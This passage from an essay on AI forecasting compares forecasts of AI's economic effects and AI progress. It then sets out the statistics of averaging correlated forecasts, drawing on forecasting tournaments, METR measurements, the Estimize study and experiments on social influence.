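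Academic economists have done most of this modeling, and the estimates above from official bodies and banks include little of it. The OECD's most optimistic scenario assumes rapid adoption and extra software, but its exposure scores still describe language models from 2023. Arnon lets the savings grow but leaves out AI's effect on research. As of July 2026, CBO had not published a figure for AI's effect beyond the next ten years, according to Dynan and colleagues. Their own largest scenario adds 1 percentage point to annual TFP growth, but they present it as an illustration and give it no probability. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that a forecast made now should include a bigger boost than CBO's 0.1 percentage points, but that nobody can know the right number.

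### What economists expect when asked directly

Surveys can pick up effects that a formula omits. The Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent US economists, asked in 2025 whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed that it would help productivity but were unsure by how much, according to Karger and colleagues.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave numerical forecasts for the US economy, both in general and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

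| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI specialists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The economists put the combined probability of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent, so their modest growth forecasts did not come mainly from doubts about the technology. The reason they gave most often was that companies take decades to make full use of inventions such as electricity and computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Most of the disagreement about long-run effects was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

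These forecasts probably depend less on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings than the formula-based estimates do. When Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow, their answers showed no relationship with the exposure ratings. This evidence is indirect, since hiring depends on much besides AI.

However, all the participants saw the same historical data, and GDP had grown by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. The median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent in every group, including the public. Each group may have had good reasons for expecting growth to stay about the same, but forecasters who anchored on the recent average would also produce these forecasts.

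The sample has limits too. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known economists. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for differences between those who took part and those who didn't, but this changed the results little. The last answers arrived in February 2026, so they don't reflect progress in AI since then.

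Institutions' own growth forecasts agree even more closely. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts for 2025–2029, from institutions including the IMF, the OECD, CBO, the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The White House budget office forecast 2.8 percent, which fits the earlier point that governments benefit from optimistic forecasts.

The eight institutions all predict growth of about 2 percent, but readers can infer very little from these forecasts about what each institution expects AI to do. The growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points, while estimates of AI's effect range from less than 0.1 to 1.5 points a year. Goldman Sachs is one of the eight, even though its 2023 estimate of AI's effect was the highest of the early ones. Its growth forecast and its AI estimate can both be right if most of the boost comes after 2029.

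### What the data show so far

US productivity data don't yet show a clear effect from AI. Total factor productivity grew by an average of about 1 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and CBO (2026) estimated that GDP grew by 1.9 percent during 2025. The five-year average includes the rebound from the pandemic in 2021, so even a rise in it would be hard to attribute to AI. GDP includes spending on data centers, which can raise growth before anyone becomes more productive by using them.

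The early forecasts mostly pass this test because they predicted little for these years. Arnon put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.01 percentage points in 2025, rising to 0.09 in 2027. Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast period begins only after companies have widely adopted AI, and in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service judged in *Productivity Growth* that use at work was probably still too limited to boost productivity immediately.

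The gains in experiments also might not show up in the national figures. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments usually cover narrow, well-defined tasks, and that researchers give participants the tools and often train them. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still have to wait a week for the client to read it.

Economists could detect a large effect of AI on productivity growth sooner than a small one. Suppose yearly growth varied at random with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and economists knew what average growth would have been without AI. A boost of 1.5 points a year would exceed two standard errors after two years. A boost of 0.6 points would take about 11 years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800.

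## Have forecasters of AI progress been wrong together?

It is too early to check most forecasts of AI's effect on growth, but forecasts of AI models' abilities can be checked much sooner because developers and testers often publish new test scores. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected those scores to rise more slowly than they did. They may have copied one another, reacted to the same evidence, or been surprised by the same advances.

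### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, began a five-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one group of specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and another of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams for months, and could win money for persuading others.

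The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them in 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
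| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

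The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their advantage on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals on average did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as expected when people make different errors. It could not help much on the AI questions, because most people had erred in the same direction.

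### Eighteen months of later forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored a more recent set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

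| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
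| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Year AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | 2026 |

Most other forecasters were less bullish than Todd about the two tests, so their forecasts were further off than the table shows. The revenue figures are harder to dismiss than test scores, because they measure what customers paid. But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

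Company leaders have private information because they can see unreleased models. They also benefit when investors expect fast progress. Over the past 18 months, better information and a motive for optimism would both have moved their forecasts in the direction that proved right, so we can't tell from their good record which one produced it. If progress slowed, the same optimism would make them the worst forecasters in the group.

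Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent will next double to 8 percent, not rise to 6. Anyone else who made the same two judgments would have been wrong in the same way without seeing Todd's forecasts, much as stock analysts were wrong together when each assumed that growth in data-center spending would fade.

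### Programmers who expected to be faster

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In early 2025 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Economists predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39 percent, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

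The two groups of experts made forecasts within a percentage point of each other, and both were wrong about the direction of the effect. They probably knew of the same earlier experiments, most of which had found large gains, often on short tasks in unfamiliar code. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence about programmers who already knew their projects well.

The slowdown itself was less certain than many headlines suggested, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2025) considered its finding that people misjudge their own speed-up much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent faster. Neither result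 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The real gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The experts' forecast of a speed-up was wrong for early 2025 but may well have come true within a year.

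### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a plan to run the panel for three years. Each month, the institute puts a new set of questions to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compares their answers with the public's. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the second round, which had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

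The professions gave broadly similar answers, and experts and superforecasters were usually close, but individuals disagreed much more. In *Wave 2*, the institute asked how likely AI was by 2040 to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert said 60 percent, but the most confident quarter of experts said 81 percent and the least confident quarter 30 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Across all questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

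AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. That doesn't make their 60 percent a bad forecast, since the event happened within the 15 years the question allowed. But it happened surprisingly early. Todd, who had given it only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, counts that as a serious miss.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question about how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers of people who responded both times.

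| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, but individual participants changed their answers in different directions. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 percent raised it by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. If most of them had simply been following the latest mood, few should have lowered their answers.

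On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do, the reverse of 2022. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups' median forecasts of task length were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey.

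The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave 80 percent, with 2050 as the most likely midpoint if it happens. Superforecasters gave 80 percent and 2047. Both groups had to predict the other panelists' opinions as well as the technology, so even an honest forecaster had reason to consider what the others believed.

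In an earlier question of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would judge, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid." The average expert said 23 percent. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* first mistakenly presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two claims differ because someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of it will. Wladawsky-Berger's summary in December 2025 still gave the figure as a probability.

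### Do most timelines come from ten people?

The tournament and the panel collect answers from each participant separately. Elsewhere, people mostly learn one another's "timelines," their estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, from blogs and conversation. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, argues that many people who report a timeline have not worked it out for themselves. If they treat each other's estimates as independent, they will become far too confident, because those estimates may all come from the same ten or so people. The post recommends that people say whose view they have adopted and why, instead of just "median 2040."

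The number in the post was a guess, and the author invited readers to help check it. In the resulting survey, 91 users of two online forums named the people they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a detailed forecasting model. The answers varied more than the post had suggested, but they may overstate how independent the respondents' views were. Some of the people named may defer to one another, and respondents who claimed an independent view may still have been influenced by someone else's predicted date. People who had worked out their own view may also have been more willing to answer. The survey covered one community in one month, so its results can't be extended to economists or superforecasters.

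The 2022 tournament is evidence that forecasters do not readily copy one another. Its participants spent months reading one another's arguments and had money at stake, yet few of them changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. People who rarely change their minds after months of argument seem unlikely to copy a stranger's forecast. Even so, both groups gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed, so they erred in the same direction despite disagreeing about extinction.

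### One measurement in many forecasts

Forecasters who never read one another can still rely on the same data, and in AI the most important shared data has been METR's time horizon measurements. METR gives AI models tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Time horizons have risen rapidly and exponentially, so people are tempted to extrapolate the trend.

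Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the time horizon trend to judge the pace of AI progress, noting that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built its forecasting model on the same measurements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called the trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. LEAP asks its panelists to forecast the trend, and Todd scored forecasts against it.

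A shared measurement doesn't force people to the same date. In that update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon that he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of work to one. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and assuming steady doubling and 2,000 working hours a year, the old values give a date in late 2031 and the new ones late 2029. (The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets the trend accelerate.)

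An error in the measurement, however, would affect everyone. If METR's tasks made every model's horizon look four times too long, all forecasts that extend the trend would be two doublings too early, or eight months at four months per doubling. The measurements are also becoming less reliable just as more people depend on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

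In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed serious weaknesses in the time-horizon method, including that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, but much of the evidence for that comes from asking the programmers. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring reported a median threefold speed-up. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial in which programmers had misjudged their speed. A whole profession could overestimate its gains in the same way, and every forecast based on those reports would then be too early.

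### Two weeks in November 2026

In early November METR published a report on Anthropic, after working inside the company for three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines within days.

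In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent. The most bullish forecaster had then put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 percent. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They supported this with half a dozen calculations, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But these relied heavily on METR's estimates, figures published by Anthropic and workers' reports of their own productivity, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The forecasters name the METR report as their biggest single source.

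Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind, and cited the same report. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gave extra weight to Patel's interview with Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano's new predictions were partly a response to METR's report. The views of Lifland's group, Patel, Christiano and Häggström were therefore not independent, because they drew on much of the same evidence.

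None of this was necessarily herding in the narrow sense. METR's staff had seen things inside Anthropic that outsiders could not, and four people who read the report separately on the same morning would all have shifted their views in the same direction that day. Häggström's case is closer to deference, but he says openly whose judgment he relies on and why he trusts it, so readers can take that into account.

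Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar acceleration. If he is right, they had anchored on their own previous dates and then caught up together. Outsiders had reason to discount what the companies said about themselves, so part of the delay was sensible. An independent report may also have made a large revision easier to explain. Reslow suggested that economic forecasters revise in small steps when there is no major news because large revisions are harder to explain. Mowshowitz also worries that some people overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

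### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's dissent

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, bases his argument on mathematics. He recalls that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, won gold at the Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

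The argument depends on whether AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is good at. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord note that AI has proved many theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this shortcoming matters less in machine learning than in mathematics, because companies mainly want methods that work. A model that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be extremely valuable even if it never produced a new theory. The argument's weak point is that testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks and many chips, far more than checking a proof requires.

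Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, for help with researching and writing the essay, so his conclusion is not independent of that group's. It is still some evidence by Goldman's test, because Patel had also been debating people who disagreed and could have found their reasons stronger.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the same program, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making large discoveries with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of that, while Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate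 a great deal once AI runs the research.

Erdil was speaking three weeks after the METR report. His dissent shows that informed people can see the same news and still make forecasts more than a decade apart, because the news provides little evidence about the assumption on which they differ. It also suggests that November's revisions were not simply the result of social pressure, since a well-known researcher could disagree in public and be invited to explain why. The medians in this debate can't be compared directly with LEAP's date of 2050, which uses a different definition and depends on what the panel will agree to.

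### Why a run of misses is a small sample

Forecasters underestimated AI performance on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad, as well as the revenue of AI companies. All six errors depend heavily on language models improving faster than expected, so anyone who failed to foresee that would have gotten most of the six wrong.

The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Results that unlikely would discredit almost any forecaster. But if fast progress tends to produce all four together, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which superforecasters put at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent. An outcome with an 8.6 percent chance is surprising, but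 a good forecaster should see one occasionally.

The timing of the errors adds some evidence. Forecasts were too low in 2022, in the summer of 2025, and apparently again in the spring of 2026, when AI almost reached the year-end medians within weeks. After the first surprise, forecasters could have raised their later forecasts by more. But even if the three errors were independent, all three would be too low one time in eight by chance, and they probably weren't independent, since the same acceleration affected the last two.

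Even a long run of shared errors would not prove herding, since forecasters who independently expected the 2024 acceleration to fade would also make the same errors. The tournament recorded people's forecasts before and after debate, and they changed little. Nobody has a record of what each forecaster believed before seeing the others' forecasts in the public revisions of November 2026.

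## How much is an average of dependent forecasts worth?

Averaging improves forecasts because different people's errors partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the error correlation, which measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if identical up to scale. A short calculation converts this correlation into the number of independent forecasts an average is worth.

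### The effective number of forecasts

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, there are n unbiased forecasts, each with an error variance of v, and every pair has the same error correlation, r. The variance of the sum of their errors is the n separate variances, each equal to v, plus the n(n − 1) covariances between one forecaster and another, each equal to rv. Dividing by n² gives

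variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 50 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
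| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An average of forecasts whose errors have correlation r is worth at most 1/r independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.5, no crowd is worth more than two independent forecasters, because everyone shares half of the error variance and averaging can remove only the other half. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) describe the same result for someone deciding whether to consult one more expert. If that expert's errors are correlated with those of the earlier experts, the extra opinion usually adds very little.

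An outsider can add much more than extra members of the group. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding ten more of the same kind raises that only to 1.9. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the original ten's raises it from 1.8 to 2.8, provided the reader gives that person about a third of the weight instead of the one-eleventh a simple average would give.

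High correlations seem to be common. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite earlier studies that found correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. If error correlations were 0.82, even a thousand forecasters would be worth only 1.2 independent ones. But a correlation between experts' estimates is not always an error correlation, since experts who are nearly right about everything also give similar estimates. When thirteen staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. They all had the same five pieces of information, so they must have weighed the information differently or made separate mistakes.

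Using different data does not guarantee independence either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two experts who rely on entirely separate indicators still agree closely if the indicators move together. A bank that tracks chip orders and a consultancy that tracks power contracts for data centers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

The formula also assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate. If one forecaster has an error variance of 1, another has a variance of 4 and their error correlation is 0.5, the variance of their average is 1.75, so a reader would do better to use the first forecast alone.

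An average can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. Suppose ten forecasters share an error with a variance of 1, and each adds a separate error with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8, and they are worth 1.2 independent forecasters. If the variance of their separate errors grows to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the effective number rises to 1.8, but the variance of their average also rises, from 1.03 to 1.10. The effective number is the variance of a single forecast divided by the variance of the average, so it can rise because the individual forecasts have become worse.

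### A bias that everyone shares

Averaging does nothing to a bias that all the forecasters have in common. If every forecast is too high by b on average, then

average squared error of the mean = b² + v / m

If forecasters share a bias of 10 and each has a typical random error of 10, one forecaster's typical total error is 14.1. Averaging ten independent forecasts reduces it to 10.5, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 10.0. The errors can be uncorrelated even with this shared bias, because correlation measures only how errors vary together around their average.

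A bias pushes forecasts in the same direction from one question to the next, whereas a correlated error may make them too high on one question and too low on another. Readers can estimate a bias and subtract it if they have enough past outcomes. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscalers' spending have been too low for three years, but that could reflect a lasting bias or a single boom that surprised everyone. On a single question, such as what companies will spend on AI in 2030, averaging doesn't remove either kind of error if all the forecasters share it.

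### Counting shared evidence ten times

A plain average can waste evidence even if no forecaster is biased or herding. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that the mean of analysts' forecasts gives too much weight to information the analysts have in common and too little to what each knows privately.

The first section's example of ten forecasters shows how much this costs. Each sees one shared signal, such as an earlier consensus or a market report, and one private signal. The eleven signals have unrelated errors, here with a variance of 1. Every forecaster sensibly averages the two signals they can see, which gives a forecast with a variance of 0.5. In the mean of the ten forecasts, the shared signal then has a weight of one half and each private signal a weight of one twentieth, so the variance of the mean is

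0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275

Someone who could see all eleven signals would give each a weight of one eleventh, for a variance of 1/11, or 0.091. The typical error of the mean is about 74 percent larger than it needs to be because the shared report, which should count only once, enters the mean through all ten forecasts.

The forecasters' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, so their average is worth 1.8 independent forecasts. Their combined evidence is worth 5.5. Most of the loss comes from how the average combines that evidence, so a better method could in principle recover some of it. Kim and colleagues suggest moving the forecast further in the direction the mean has recently changed, which is one of several corrections covered in the next section.

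### Why exaggeration can help

Forecasters who exaggerate their private evidence partly undo the double counting. The table keeps the ten forecasters and eleven signals but changes the weight each forecaster puts on their own signal. The reputation and contest rows use the weights that Ottaviani and Sørensen derived for the case where private evidence is as precise as the consensus.

| Forecasters' aim | Weight on private signal | Error variance of one forecaster | Error variance of the average |
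|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Individual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| The most accurate average | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) finds that a contest makes each forecaster slightly less accurate but their average considerably more accurate than if they had all told the truth. In its general model, the forecaster closest to the outcome wins a prize. Each forecaster has one common and one private signal, and exaggerates the private one.

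In the example, exaggerating with any weight between 0.5 and about 1.3 produces a better average than honest forecasts do, although a weight above 1 means deliberately leaning away from the shared report. Exaggeration only helps if forecasters exaggerate in different directions. Chen and Jiang found that stock analysts exaggerated good news and held back bad news, which pushes all their forecasts upward and adds a bias that averaging can't remove.

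### The Estimize study

Da and Huang used Estimize, the earnings-forecasting website from the first section, to test whether forecasters' use of shared information makes a real consensus worse. Before running their experiment, they examined 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements by 730 companies between March 2012 and March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. They could tell from the site's logs whether users had spent more than five seconds on the page of existing forecasts before making their own.

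Users who had looked at the page were about 0.7 cents a share more accurate. But if everyone had looked, the consensus was about 3.8 cents less accurate than if nobody had, a large difference given that the median error was 3 cents. Da and Huang also split the forecasts for each announcement into two groups and averaged each group. The average of the users who had not looked was closer to actual earnings 59 percent of the time.

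A simple identity explains how better forecasts can make a worse average:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the forecasts around their own average. Suppose two people forecast 90 and 130 and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Each forecast is 20 away from the average of 110, so the diversity is 400. Subtracting this from 500 leaves 100, the squared error of the average forecast. If both people move halfway toward 110, to 100 and 120, their average squared error falls by 300 to 200, but diversity also falls by 300, and the average forecast is still 110, with the same error as before.

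On Estimize, users who looked at the page had a smaller average squared error than those who hadn't in 54 percent of announcements, but their forecasts were less diverse in 59 percent. The loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

These comparisons could mislead if people mostly looked at the page when they had little information of their own. To address this, Da and Huang ran the 2015 experiment, in which they hid the page from randomly chosen users. The full experiment covered 103 announcements, with at least 15 pairs of blind and ordinary forecasts for each. The blind consensus was more accurate for 62 of them. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but if the two kinds of consensus were equally good, 62 or more wins would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. The result is still fairly good evidence, though far weaker than the reported p-value implies.

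The pilot is also less impressive in detail. The blind consensus beat the revised one for ten of 13 stocks, but the two differed by half a cent a share or less for 11 of the 13. The largest difference was for Gilead, where the blind consensus did worse by almost 3 cents, nearly enough to cancel its ten wins combined.

The experiment may understate the benefit of full independence, because even blind users could see the Wall Street consensus, which gave both groups a common starting point. The improvement after Estimize made the whole site blind is consistent with the experiment, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The improvement was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, where the share of cases in which Estimize beat Wall Street rose from 62 to 67 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

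Da and Huang also identified the users whose forecasts others viewed most. These users were no more accurate than the rest, but when they forecast above the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise. An early mistake by a popular user could therefore remain in the average.

### When influence helps

In a laboratory experiment, seeing other people's answers made a group's estimates more alike without making their average clearly better or worse. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. They asked each student for five successive estimates of quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

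When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error did not change significantly and, if anything, fell slightly. The study's title therefore overstates the damage to the average. However, the range of estimates narrowed until the truth often lay near its edge or outside it, and the students grew more confident without becoming collectively more accurate. Both effects would mislead a reader who uses the spread of published forecasts as a margin of error.

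Influence can also make an average more accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had equal influence, a network with a dominant central member, or a control group with no contact. With equal influence, group estimates reliably improved as people exchanged information. In centralized networks, the group's error was more likely to grow.

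Equal influence among forecasters can make their average more accurate if those who know more are less willing to change their answers. Suppose the truth is 100, one person says 100 and stays there, and another says 140 and then moves halfway toward the first, to 120. Their average improves from 120 to 110. But if everybody watches the person who said 140, revising toward that answer can pull the average away from the truth.

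In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of influence depended on the combination of how centralized the network was and how people's first estimates were distributed, so the same network could help on one question and hurt on another.

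The accuracy of a crowd's answer also depends on which earlier answers people see. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions. The crowd's answer was worse when participants saw its running answer before giving their own than when they saw no earlier answers. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference.

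Institutional forecasters are probably closer to the harmful cases. A bank's economists may talk to a few peers at other banks, but they also see the same published consensus and IMF forecast as everyone else. A widely read forecast can affect a group as a dominant member would, even if no one is in charge.

### Asking the same AI models

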